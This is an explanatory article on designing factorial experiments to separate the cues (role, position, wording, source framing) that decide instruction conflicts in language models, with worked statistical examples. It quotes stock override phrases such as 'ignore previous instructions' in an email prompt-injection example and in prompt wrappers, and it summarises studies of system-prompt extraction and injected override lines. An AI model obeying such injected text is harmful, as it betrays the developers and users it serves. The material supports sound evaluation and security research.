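# Factorial and conjoint designs for finding which cues decide instruction conflicts in language models

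## Why a single conflict cannot show which cue a model follows

Factorial and conjoint designs are experiments that vary several features of a case at once, in combinations that let the experimenter work out what each feature contributes. Factorial designs come from agricultural field trials, and conjoint analysis comes from survey research. Both are well suited to studying instruction conflicts in large language models, where a prompt contains two or more instructions that no single reply can satisfy together. Such conflicts are common because a model can receive instructions from an application's developer, its user and the web pages it fetches, and these instructions often conflict. The model's reply shows which instruction it followed, but not why it followed that one.

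Take a coding assistant. The developer's standing instructions, which sit in a "system message" at the top of the conversation, include the line "Name every field in camelCase" (as in accountId). Further down, a user asks for a record of account data and adds: "You must name every field in snake_case, as the official style guide requires" (as in account_id). The model writes snake_case. At least five explanations fit:

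- The winning instruction came in a user message, and the model gives user messages more weight than system messages.
- It came later, and the model follows whatever it read last.
- It had the firmer wording, "you must" against a plain request.
- It named a better-sounding source, an official style guide.
- The model tends to write snake_case for this kind of data whatever anyone asks.

The first four explanations involve, in order, role, position, phrasing strength and framing. Each of these is a cue, which is any feature of an instruction's delivery that may affect whether the model follows it. The fifth explanation concerns the instruction's content, not its delivery. Sending the same prompt a thousand times would give a precise estimate of how often the model uses snake_case, but it would not rule out any of the five explanations. This problem is general because, as *Position, Role or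 Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) points out, an instruction's source sets its position, role and label at once.

The model may also be unable to keep to camelCase reliably, in which case it would produce the same reply with no conflict in the prompt. In *IH-Challenge*, which presents a training dataset from the AI company OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) say that training models to rank instructions properly is hard partly because a failure to respect the ranking can look just like a failure to follow instructions. The experimenter can easily check whether the model can follow the camelCase instruction by sending it alone. The cues are harder to separate, partly because of how a chat prompt reaches the model.

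### How messages become one text

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The role names the kind of speaker: system, user, assistant (the model itself) and, in many formats, tool, for the output of a program that the model has called. The model receives the conversation as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), not as a list. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for users of a popular software library, explains that every chat model continues this sequence, just as a plain language model does. A chat template, a formatting script that comes with the model, turns the list into the sequence by writing out the messages in order, with control tokens between them to mark where each one starts and which role it has.

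For the naming conflict, a typical template would put the camelCase line between markers that open and close the system message, then the request with its snake_case rule between markers that open and close the user's message, and finally a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that final marker, the model might continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers differ from model to model, even between two models fine-tuned (trained further) from the same base.

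The role reaches the model as a few tokens in a long string. The same string also carries the instruction's wording, its position and any mention of its source. The format doesn't force the model to treat role markers as special. The model has to learn that in training, and it may instead learn another cue that predicts the right answer equally well.

Templates also tie role to position. Developers usually put the system message first, and some formats require it. Laddha and colleagues found that the template of Qwen 3.5, a family of open-weight models, rejects a system message anywhere else. The term "system message" can also be confusing. In the format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the system message carries settings such as the date and the level of reasoning effort, while a separate developer message holds what most people call the system prompt. OpenAI's guide to that format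 says the model is meant to resolve conflicts in this order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

### The instruction hierarchy

That order comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which proposed it for security. Suppose an email assistant opens a message telling it to "ignore previous instructions" and forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model gives that text the same standing as its developer's instructions, it may well comply. Wallace and colleagues argued that models had no notion of privilege, and proposed that system messages outrank user messages, which in turn outrank tool outputs and other third-party text. Under this scheme, a model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher-ranked ones, such as a user's request that a car-sales bot reply in Spanish. It should ignore an instruction that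 conflicts with them, or refuse if it cannot simply ignore it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of both kinds and reported large gains in resistance to attacks, including some types absent from the training data.

Under the hierarchy, camelCase should win the naming conflict because it is in the system message. That rule depends only on role, but later versions also use the order of messages. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how its models should behave, gives each message a level of authority based on its role. When two messages at the same level conflict, the later one supersedes the earlier. If the user had asked for camelCase and then, two messages later, for snake_case, the model should switch. Position is therefore a legitimate cue only between messages of equal authority, but a model that simply followed the latest instruction would still behave correctly in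 a good share of ordinary conversations.

Benchmarks built on the hierarchy check whether a model follows the higher-ranked instruction. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks and ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. Each task comes in three settings. The reference setting puts all the instructions in one user message to measure whether the model can do the task at all. The aligned setting spreads compatible instructions over several message types, and the conflict setting adds a lower-ranked instruction that contradicts the main one. Code scores how well the reply carries out the main instruction, so a model scores lower if it follows the contradictory instruction or tries to follow both. GPT-4o, the best of the 13 models tested, dropped from 91.9 in the reference setting to 70.0 in the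 conflict setting, and Llama-3.1-70B from 92.3 to 14.0.

Those models date from 2024, and the best current ones do far better. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflict scenarios and found overall compliance between 32.9% and 97.8%. Average compliance was 84.6% when a user contradicted the system message and 69.6% when text inside a tool's output contradicted the user.

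The reference setting in IHEval addresses the incompetence explanation by showing what each model can do without a conflict, but it does not separate role from position. The newer benchmark does not separate them either. A system message normally comes before the user's request, which comes before the resulting tool output, so in both kinds of conflict the instruction the model should follow is also the earliest. A model that ignored roles and followed the earliest instruction would score very well. The 15-point gap between the two averages also cannot be attributed to the roles involved, because the two sets of scenarios partly test different requirements. For example, limits on permitted topics appear only in the system-user conflicts, and attempts to derail the user's task appear only in the tool conflicts.

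### Confounding, and the cells that remove it

Statisticians call this problem confounding. Two possible causes are confounded when they vary together in the data, so their effects cannot be separated. In one group of two-turn conversations in IHEval, models scored 17.7 on average when a formatting rule was in the system message and the user's current message contradicted it. They scored 84.2 when the rule was in the user's current message and the contradiction was in the previous turn. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high score to training, which usually teaches models to follow the most recent instruction when a user changes their mind. That is plausible, but the rule moved from the system role to the user role as well as from the start of the conversation to the end, so a model that simply favored user messages could have produced the same jump.

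In experimental design, a cue that the experimenter sets, such as role, is called a factor. Its levels are the values it can take, here system and user. A cell is one combination of levels across all the factors, such as "system role, first position".

In a simpler version of the naming conflict, both instructions have the same plain wording and neither mentions a source. One is in a system message and the other is in a user message. The table shows the role and position of the camelCase instruction in two prompts; the snake_case instruction always has the other role and the other position. The last three columns show the expected replies from three imaginary models, each of which always follows a single rule.

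| Prompt | Role of camelCase instruction | Its position | If user messages win | If later messages win | If the model always writes snake_case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | system | first | snake_case | snake_case | snake_case |
| B | user | last | camelCase | camelCase | snake_case |

Prompt A is the original conflict, and prompt B has the same layout with the two naming rules swapped. A camelCase reply to B rules out a fixed habit of writing snake_case. But the role and position columns are identical for A and B, so the role and position explanations fit any pair of replies equally well. Adding more naming rules, tasks or repetitions in the same layout doesn't help distinguish them.

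Two more cells separate them. In both of these prompts the user message comes before the system message.

| Prompt | Role of camelCase instruction | Its position | If user messages win | If later messages win | If the model always writes snake_case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | system | last | snake_case | camelCase | snake_case |
| D | user | first | camelCase | snake_case | snake_case |

Here role and position favor different instructions, so the two rules make opposite predictions. Real models seldom follow one rule every time, so an experimenter would send each prompt many times, over many different conflicts, and compare rates. Suppose the model used camelCase in 30% of its replies to C and 70% of its replies to D. The user role would then outweigh the later position in this model, but it would not decide every reply.

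Some templates reject a late system message, which rules out both C and D. The experimenter then has to use other comparisons, such as sending the developer's line as a user message in its usual first position. The opening example also had two other cues, wording (plain or forceful) and source (named or not). Adding both as two-level factors of the camelCase instruction raises the number of cells from four to sixteen.

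### What an auditor wants the answer for

An auditor, meaning anyone who tests a model before relying on it, needs to know which cue the model follows partly to predict its behaviour in untested layouts. Developers often rearrange prompts. They might repeat a policy in a reminder after the user's message, or move it out of the system message to suit a different model. Agents that work through long tasks also accumulate tool results and saved notes below the original instructions. If position drives the choice, the late reminder helps and the added text is a danger. If role drives it, the added text matters much less, and a reminder sent in the user role may carry little weight. A compliance score from one fixed layout is equally consistent with both predictions.

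The other use is to check whether a model responds to the role itself or to another cue that usually accompanies it. This may matter more for security, because different people control different cues. The application sets each message's role. Someone who plants text in a web page normally cannot change that role, but they can write forcefully and claim any source. A defence that relies on the role marker is therefore better than one that relies on tone, even if both score the same on a benchmark.

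Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that the usual training and test sets put hostile instructions only in the user role, so a model could do well by recognising hostile phrases without attending to roles. To check, they fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data built using the approach of Wallace and colleagues. They then gave it system messages with rules about what to refuse, and inserted a line telling the model to ignore those rules in either the user message or the system message. A model that respects roles should be more willing to accept the override when it comes from the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time with the line in the user message and 99.2% with it in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% and 74% of the time, so by this measure the security training had made it less sensitive to role.

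In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by present standards, on about 2,300 harmless examples. The fine-tuned model withstood one family of attempts to extract the system message 90% of the time, up from 10%. But when Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the outputs barely changed. The model had learned which types of task tend to appear in system messages, and it followed those tasks in either message instead of telling the roles apart.

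Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this but exposed another shortcut. Accuracy on a password-checking test fell from 100% to below 50% when a few bland sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before the key instruction in the system message. Inserting empty filler tokens instead, or altering the numbers that encode each token's position, produced the same gradual decline, which indicates that distance was responsible and not the meaning of the added sentences. The model had been giving priority to the text nearest the start of the prompt. That works perfectly when every system message opens with its key instruction, as all of them did in the original training and test data.

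## Building prompts in which each cue varies on its own

To vary only one cue, an experimenter first fixes the wording of the instructions. In the naming conflict, these are "Name every field in camelCase" and "Name every field in snake_case". Laddha and colleagues build their prompts this way, and in most of their experiments a message contains only the instruction and, for most sources, a one-line label above it. Code assembles each prompt from a stored list, so the wording stays the same across cells.

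The table shows one way to set the four cues for the camelCase instruction. The snake_case instruction always appears as a plainly worded user message with a neutral label, so that only one side of the conflict changes.

| Cue | One level | The other level |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Label and instruction in a system message | The same two lines in a user message |
| Position | Before the snake_case instruction | After it |
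| Phrasing strength | "This is a mild preference." before the instruction | "This is a strict requirement." before the instruction |
| Framing | "Source: document A" above the instruction | "Source: official style guide" above the instruction |

### Setting the four cues

**Role.** Laddha and colleagues put the line "Operator policy for this deployment." above the instruction. They send both lines in a real system message in some prompts and in a user message in others. Keeping the label in both versions lets them change the role without also changing the framing. They also place each version both before and after the opposing instruction, which makes four layouts.

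**Position.** An instruction has a position relative to the instruction it conflicts with and another relative to the task (here, the request for a record of account data). Two instructions and a task can go in six orders. If the task always comes last, the later instruction is also nearer to the task, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that follows the later instruction from one that follows the nearer. Putting the task first separates the two rules, because the earlier instruction is then nearer. In the other two orders, the task comes between the instructions, and the later instruction may read as a correction to the request. An experimenter can vary the task's position as another factor or keep it constant. Laddha and colleagues vary it in their largest experiment and always put the task last in their role test.

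Researchers usually vary phrasing strength with a wrapper, a short text placed around an unchanged instruction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) crossed five wrappers for system instructions with five for user instructions. The 25 combinations and three control conditions, each combined with 41 conflicts, 50 tasks and both ways of assigning the rules, gave 114,800 prompts per model.

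Their wrappers differ in more than strength, however. The plainest system wrapper adds no words, while the "authority" wrapper adds 19, some of them after the instruction. Those words include the claim that the model's configuration is "locked and takes absolute priority over any user input". This wording is firmer, but it is also longer and adds framing by making a claim about the instruction's standing. If the authority wrapper wins more conflicts than the plain one, any of these differences could be responsible.

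A cleaner scale uses sentences of equal length that differ only in firmness, such as "This is a mild preference", "This is a firm request" and "This is a strict requirement". Each has five words, but the experimenter should also check that the token counts match. The experimenter can measure the effect of adding any sentence at all by including a version without one.

A neutral label is a better baseline for testing framing than no label, because adding a label also adds a line of text. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) studies how a Gemma 4 model from Google chooses between two conflicting documents, using "Document A" as a neutral header and "Official Guideline" or "Team Update" as framed headers. Laddha and colleagues use only one label wording for each source and don't label the user's instruction. Their design can therefore hold a label constant while the role changes,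 but it can't measure how much the label's wording matters.

The surrounding text can also introduce framing. For 50 of their scenarios, Laddha and colleagues placed the instructions inside realistic documents, such as a system prompt of about 200 words. Their validation program rejected any document that ranked the sources, and their writing guide banned sentences saying that someone had confirmed or approved the instruction. Such a sentence next to only one of the instructions would have made the experiment a test of credibility. Early drafts also contained facts that favoured one option on its merits. One draft said that a file listing code owners was out of date, which gave the model a good reason not to look owners up there, regardless of who told it to.

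### How changing one cue can change another

A prompt that looks balanced as a list of messages may not be balanced once the chat template has turned it into text. Gemma 3's template has no separate system role and puts system text into the user's turn. For that model, "system message" and "start of the user message" are nearly the same string, so an experiment has no real role factor to vary. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found almost no effect of the system channel in Gemma 3 27B and suggest that the template is a plausible reason. We can therefore infer little from this result about how the model would treat a real system role.

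Laddha and colleagues guard against such changes by checking every request before sending it. Their code blocks any message that the model's format would drop, rename or reject. Experimenters who use a hosted service may not be able to do this, because the provider can add or rearrange text without showing them.

When a model can call tools, the prompt includes a description of each one. Laddha and colleagues report that all three chat formats they used put these descriptions in the system or developer turn. An instruction in the real system message therefore sits beside the tool list, while the same instruction in a user message comes after it. Changing the instruction's role also changes its distance from the tool list, and repeating the comparison can't separate the effects of role and distance. Tasks that only ask for text in a certain format don't need a tool list, so the experimenter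 can analyse them separately.

Message boundaries can also affect which instruction a model follows. A common control puts both instructions in one user message to see which one the model prefers when neither has a higher role. Balp-Straffon and colleagues subtract the rate at which a model follows the first instruction in this control from the rate at which it follows the system message in a system-user conflict. But going from the control to the conflict changes one instruction's role and also splits one message into two. Laddha and colleagues tested the split alone. They sent a user's instruction and a saved note either as two user messages or inside the message containing the task, in both orders, and found that the split by itself changed which instruction usually won. A better control for role would therefore use two user messages.

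The content of the instructions can also favour one side. Laddha and colleagues require the competing options in a scenario to be within 20% of each other in length. Nine of their first fifty scenarios failed this check, and the refusal scenarios failed systematically because "Decline and ..." was always a word longer than its opposite. In scenarios about which tool to call, they tell the model that every tool does the same work and returns the same result, so no tool has a practical advantage.

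### Cells that cannot exist and cells left out

Some combinations of levels are missing from a design because they can't be built. Qwen 3.5, for example, can't take a late system message, so Laddha and colleagues run three layouts on it instead of four. The effect of a late system message on that model is undefined rather than unknown. Experimenters can still test the system role against the user role in first position, and should use only that test when comparing Qwen 3.5 with a model that accepts all four layouts.

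Other cells are missing because the experimenter chose not to run them. Trying to write the prompt is a way to check whether a cell is impossible. Fitch uses two versions of the header, three wordings of the documents, and three counts of a set phrase, which makes 18 combinations, and excludes eight as impossible or contradictory. One kind really is impossible. If two documents are identical apart from the answer, a phrase that appears in one must appear in both, so it can't appear exactly once.

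Fitch also excludes prompts with a neutral header above a sentence such as "Official guidelines state the required system is Agile", on the grounds that the sentence already carries the framing. Such prompts are possible to write. Omitting them keeps the conditions tidy, but the study then cannot show what the official-sounding sentence does without an official-sounding header. This problem is called aliasing, where two effects cannot be told apart because the design omits the cells that would separate them. A later experiment could separate these effects by running the missing prompt, which is not possible for a cell that the template forbids.

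### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means swapping which content fills which slot, so that a model's preference for one of the answers cancels out. Suppose the experimenter wants to measure the effects of framing and position in the naming conflict. One instruction is labeled "official style guide" and the other "team note". Varying which rule gets the official label and which rule comes first gives four cells. Fitch uses the same scheme for pairs of conflicting documents.

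| Cell | First instruction | Second instruction | Replies in camelCase (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team note: snake_case | Official guide: camelCase | 66% |
| 2 | Official guide: camelCase | Team note: snake_case | 44% |
| 3 | Team note: camelCase | Official guide: snake_case | 16% |
| 4 | Official guide: snake_case | Team note: camelCase | 34% |

Call the four percentages y1 to y4. Each is the sum of four parts. The first, c, is the model's average rate of using camelCase. The second, f, is the push from the official label, which counts as plus when camelCase has that label and minus when snake_case has it. The third, p, is the push from coming second, which counts as plus when camelCase is second and minus when it is first. The last part, r, is a residual whose sign is the product of the other two signs:

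- y1 = c + f + p + r
- y2 = c + f − p − r
- y3 = c − f − p + r
- y4 = c − f + p − r

With four equations and four unknowns, each part has an exact solution. Adding all four equations leaves 4c, because every other term appears twice with a plus and twice with a minus. Changing the signs of some equations before adding isolates each of the other parts.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
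| Content preference (c) | (66 + 44 + 16 + 34) / 4 | 40% |
| Framing (f) | (66 + 44 − 16 − 34) / 4 | 15 points |
| Position (p) | (66 − 44 − 16 + 34) / 4 | 10 points |
| Residual (r) | (66 − 44 + 16 − 34) / 4 | 1 point |

With the cues balanced, this imaginary model uses camelCase 40% of the time, so it has a mild preference for snake_case. Moving the official label from the snake_case rule to the camelCase rule raises camelCase use by 30 points, and moving the camelCase rule from first to second raises it by 20. These differences are twice the values of f and p in the table, which measure the change from the midpoint. Papers vary in whether they report the half-effect or the full difference, so readers need to check before comparing results.

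Many evaluations swap only the order, which here would mean running only cells 1 and 2, where camelCase always has the official label. The official instruction wins 66% and 44% of the time in those cells, an average of 55%, so the label appears to matter very little. In cells 3 and 4, where snake_case has the official label, the official instruction wins 84% and 66% of the time, an average of 75%. The true figure for the label is the average across all four cells, 65%. Swapping the order cancels the effect of position but leaves the preference for snake_case mixed in with the effect of the label.

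Swapping only the content instead confounds the label with position. In cells 1 and 3 the official instruction always comes second, so its average win rate of 75% combines the advantages of the label and the later position. Fitch reports that in pilot runs without counterbalancing, the model's preference for certain words produced a spurious swing of 1.58 nats (units of log-odds), which multiplies the odds of one answer by almost five.

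The residual checks the design by measuring whether the model uses camelCase more when the official label comes second, regardless of which rule has that label. There is usually no reason to expect this, so a large residual suggests a mistake in building the prompts or a preference for camelCase that changes with the order of the labels. A large residual can also appear when rates are close to 0% or 100%, because the cues can't push them much further.

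Framing and position can interact even when the residual is small. If the official label gave an instruction an extra advantage in second place, camelCase use would rise in cell 1 and fall by the same amount in cell 3. These changes would cancel in the residual but inflate both the framing and position estimates. Detecting the extra advantage requires more cells in which both instructions have the same label, which show the effect of position alone.

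In designs with more cues, the experimenter likewise sends each layout twice, the second time with the two rules exchanged, so the sixteen cells of the naming conflict require 32 prompts per task. Balp-Straffon and colleagues make this swap within every conflict. Laddha and colleagues, who have up to five options per scenario, mostly spread the swaps across scenarios, so that each source carries each option equally often overall. This needs fewer prompts, but the model's preferences among the options then cancel only on average, and only if the code assigns the options evenly.

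An audit of hiring decisions shows how cues can vary together when a design leaves out some pairings. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models to rate job applications from 1 to 5, changing only the applicant's name. The main part of the audit paired every application with every name, so the applications shown with Black and White names had the same average baseline rating, 3.18. A smaller part, meant to test whether rewording the question mattered, used only some of the pairings. Because of an arithmetic accident in the schedule, each application appeared with only certain names, and those with Black names had a lower average baseline rating (2.96) than those with White names (3.39).

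With the first new wording, Black names received an average rating of 3.01 and White names 3.43, so the wording seemed to have exposed a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran then reassigned the names so that every application had the same number from each group, and the averages became 3.23 and 3.17. The equivalent mistake in an instruction-conflict experiment would be to give the system role mostly rules that are easy for the model to follow. The experimenter can catch this before sending any prompts by tabulating how often each rule appears at each level of each cue.

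### Single-instruction controls

The experimenter checks that the model would follow each instruction on its own by deleting the other one and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested each rule alone in the system message and alone in the user message. All eight models complied at least 94% of the time in both cases, so low compliance during a conflict wasn't due to difficult rules.

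Each control should match the cell it is meant to explain. Laddha and colleagues send each side of every conflict alone in the same layout, which takes 9,840 control prompts for each model and thinking setting in their largest experiment. They found that models carried out an unopposed instruction from a user more often than the same instruction from a tool result, by between 0.07 and 25.44 percentage points. Some of the user's advantage over the tool in a conflict therefore comes from models being less inclined to act on tool text even when nothing opposes it, rather than from priority. Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran their controls only with the plainest wrappers, so their controls don't show how models would respond to a wrapper such as "Ignore all previous instructions" followed by a harmless formatting rule when the prompt contains no conflicting instruction.

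A third control sends the task with no naming rule. If a model writes snake_case in 90% of these replies, its near-perfect compliance with the snake_case instruction when sent alone is weak evidence that the instruction affected its output. For that model, compliance in the camelCase control is stronger evidence, because it requires the model to depart from its default.

### Scoring the replies

Experimenters usually choose conflicts that a program can score. A program can quickly check whether field names contain underscores or internal capitals, and it gives the same answer every time. Laddha and colleagues' code checks which tool a model called first, where it first wrote a file, the order in which it ran three steps, whether it carried out or declined a restricted action, or the format of its answer.

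The options must exclude one another, and some that seem to do so overlap. Valid JSON is generally also valid YAML, another data format, so a JSON file can satisfy an instruction to use either. In the naming conflict, a field called "owner" fits both camelCase and snake_case, so the task has to require names of two or more words. The program also has to distinguish following an instruction from mentioning it. If a model writes "I will use camelCase" and then names a field account_id, it has used snake_case. Laddha and colleagues tested their format checkers on 1,382 written replies, including near-misses of this kind.

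Code can also be consistently wrong. Balp-Straffon and colleagues revised 19 of their 41 checkers after reading sample replies. One checker assumed that a reply with no past-tense verbs was in the present tense, so it gave credit to a reply in the future tense. If such errors are more common at one level of a cue, they will look like an effect of that cue.

A program can sort the replies to a naming conflict into five groups:

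- The reply follows the camelCase instruction.
- It follows the snake_case instruction.
- It mixes the two, or gives two versions.
- It follows neither, for example by using kebab-case (account-id).
- It contains no record at all, because the model refused, asked a question or stopped early.

Only the first two are decided replies, meaning usable replies that follow one of the conflicting instructions. Counting a mixed reply as half a win for each side can mislead, because apparent compromises are often lopsided. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between personas, such as a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. They put both personas in one system prompt with equal standing and asked five small and mid-sized models ordinary questions. No simple program can score such replies, so another language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, judged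 them.

It classified 45% of the replies as following one persona, 30% as blending the two, 23% as answering from each in turn and 2% as refusing. It also placed each reply on a five-point scale between the two personas. Of the 4,348 blended replies, 35% were off the midpoint. In the buyer-seller conflict, 62% of the blends leaned toward the buyer.

Lee and colleagues checked the scale with single-persona prompts, and the average scores for opposite personas were 2.58 to 3.76 points apart out of a possible 4. The share of lopsided compromises is less certain. A second judge model, GLM-5.2, gave a similar breakdown of reply types but placed 54% of the compromises off the midpoint. Either figure is too high to treat a compromise as a tie, so an experimenter should record it as a separate outcome and, where possible, measure which way it leans.

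Models' replies often don't mention that the instructions conflict. When Lee and colleagues asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, 72% of replies acknowledged a conflict, but only 22% of replies to ordinary questions stated it openly. Searching replies for comments about conflicting instructions would therefore miss most of the cases in which a model had to choose.

Refusals need similar care. A model trained on the instruction hierarchy may refuse a user's request because it conflicts with the system message, in which case the model has arguably followed the system instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found refusal rates between 0.1% and 6.9% across their eight models. A difference that large can matter when a cue's effect is only a few points.

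Many studies leave out undecided replies and report each side's share of the rest. That is reasonable for measuring which instruction the model follows when it follows one, but the cues can also affect whether it follows one at all. Lee and colleagues presented the same pair of personas in three ways and compared the mix of reply types using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no overlap. The distance averaged 0.283 between the three presentations and 0.032 between simple paraphrases of one of them. Listing the personas separately produced more replies that answered from each in turn, while merging their traits into one description produced more that took a side. Keeping only the one-sided replies would discard a different share of the data under each presentation.

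This can reverse a result. In the invented example below, an experimenter sends the camelCase instruction 100 times in each role, always against the same snake_case instruction.

| Role of camelCase instruction | camelCase replies | snake_case replies | Undecided | Share of decided replies | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% | 40% |
| User | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 55% |

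The system role appears to help the camelCase instruction by 12 points among decided replies, but to hurt it by 15 points among all replies. Both calculations are correct. The first measures what the model does when it makes a choice, and the second measures how often the developer gets camelCase. Depending on how the undecided replies in the system row would have gone, the camelCase share there could have been anywhere from 40% to 80%, so the data can't show which role would have done better if the model had always chosen.

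Laddha and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which took no action in roughly a fifth of their usable replies, often because they asked for missing material. When the operator's instruction came first, putting it in the real developer message rather than a labelled user message raised its share of decided replies by 1.31 points in the smaller model and 4.47 in the larger. Across all usable replies, the gains were between 5.25 and 12.20 points. Both measures showed a gain, but the first alone would suggest that the role made little difference.

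## Estimating main effects and interactions from crossed prompts

After code scores the replies, the experimenter has one number per cell and uses these numbers to estimate what each cue contributed. The invented example in this section uses three cues with two levels each, giving eight cells (a 2×2×2 design). The target is the instruction whose delivery varies. It appears in a user or system message, before or after the opposing instruction, with plain wording ("This is a mild preference") or strong wording ("This is a strict requirement"). The opposing instruction is always in a plainly worded user message. The prompts counterbalance the two naming rules. The table shows the share of decided replies that follow the target.

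| Role of target | Position of target | Plain wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | First | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| System | First | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| User | Last | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| System | Last | 0.80 | 0.90 |

### Main effects and simple effects

The main effect of role is the average of the four system cells minus the average of the four user cells. The other two main effects work the same way.

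| Factor | Average at one level | Average at the other | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | User: 0.50 | System: 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Position | First: 0.40 | Last: 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Wording | Plain: 0.50 | Strong: 0.60 | +0.10 |

Role and wording both have a main effect of 0.10. Strong wording raises the target's share by 0.10 in every row of the first table, but the effect of the system role depends on the target's position. It lowers the share by 0.10 when the target comes first and raises it by 0.30 when the target comes last. These two figures are the simple effects of role, and the main effect is their average.

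A developer who saw only the main effect might move an instruction into the system message and expect to gain 10 points. System messages usually come first, so the developer would lose 10 points instead. The main effect also depends on the design, which puts the target first in half the prompts. If 90% of the developer's real prompts put it first, the average effect of the system role on those prompts is 0.9 × (−0.10) + 0.1 × 0.30, or −0.06. The average marginal component effect (AMCE), the version of the main effect used in conjoint analysis, has the same problem. When simple effects have opposite signs, the experimenter should report them separately.

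The role-by-position interaction is the difference between the two simple effects of role: 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40. The simple effects of position give the same result, because moving the target from first to last adds 0.10 in the user role and 0.50 in the system role. Some researchers instead report half the difference, 0.20, which is how far each simple effect of role lies from the main effect of 0.10: 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, and 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30.

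### The same estimates as regression coefficients

Most researchers get these numbers from a regression. Code each factor as −1 or +1, with R = +1 for system, P = +1 for last and W = +1 for strong wording. The model is then:

share = b₀ + b₁R + b₂P + b₃W + b₄RP + b₅RW + b₆PW + b₇RPW

The equation has eight coefficients for eight cells, so it reproduces every cell exactly. Because the design is balanced, each coefficient is the average of the eight shares after multiplying each share by the term's value in that cell, +1 or −1. For example, the product RP is +1 for user-first and system-last and −1 for the other two combinations, so b₄ is (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.60) / 8 = 0.10.

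| Term | Coefficient | Effect it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.55 | Average of all eight cells |
| Role | 0.05 | Main effect of 0.10 |
| Position | 0.15 | Main effect of 0.30 |
| Wording | 0.05 | Main effect of 0.10 |
| Role × position | 0.10 | Half-difference of 0.20, or difference of differences of 0.40 |
| The other three products | 0 | No interaction |

Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect. For system-last with strong wording, every term is positive and they add up to 0.55 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.90, as in the table of cells.

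Many researchers code the levels as 0 and 1 instead. With user, first and plain as the zeros, the same eight cells give a constant of 0.40, a role coefficient of −0.10, position and wording coefficients of +0.10, and a role-by-position coefficient of +0.40. The role coefficient has changed sign. As Andrew Gelman points out in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), each factor's own coefficient under this coding is its effect when the other factors equal zero. Here it is the effect of role when the target comes first, which is the only role effect you could measure by starting from a single baseline prompt. Someone who reads it as a main effect will conclude that the system role hurts, when on average it helps.

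If a chat template forbids a late system message, the two system-last cells can't be run, and no regression can estimate the role-by-position interaction. Software may still report an estimate if the experimenter has dropped other terms, but it comes from assuming those terms are zero rather than from the model's replies.

### Interactions depend on the scale

In the example, strong wording adds 0.10 to the share at every combination of the other factors, so wording doesn't interact with them when effects are measured in shares. Many analysts instead use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the share. On that scale, the effect of strong wording varies with the other factors.

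| Role and position | Change in share | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| User, first | 0.40 to 0.50 | +0.41 |
| System, first | 0.30 to 0.40 | +0.44 |
| User, last | 0.50 to 0.60 | +0.41 |
| System, last | 0.80 to 0.90 | +0.81 |

Going from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the failures, which is a bigger step in log-odds than going from 0.40 to 0.50. So strong wording has the same effect everywhere when measured in probability, but about twice the effect for a late system message when measured in log-odds.

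Psychologists have long known about this problem. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered an imaginary memory experiment in which recall falls faster over time in one condition than in another. This doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition, because recall probability is only an indirect measure of the information left in memory, and nobody knows the exact function that connects them. Loftus drew four plausible functions. Two preserved the interaction, one removed it, and one reversed it.

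Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use an everyday example to show that equal differences on one scale can be unequal on another. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h. They call an interaction removable if it disappears under some change of scale that preserves the order of the values. Only a crossover interaction, in which the order of one factor's levels depends on the other factor, cannot be removed this way.

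The role-by-position interaction in the example is a crossover. The user role does better when the target comes first and the system role does better when it comes last, and this remains true under any order-preserving change of scale. In log-odds, for example, the simple effects of role with plain wording still have opposite signs, at −0.44 when the target comes first and +1.39 when it comes last. The absence of an interaction between wording and position is specific to the scale, because both factors have effects of their own and rescaling can create an interaction between them.

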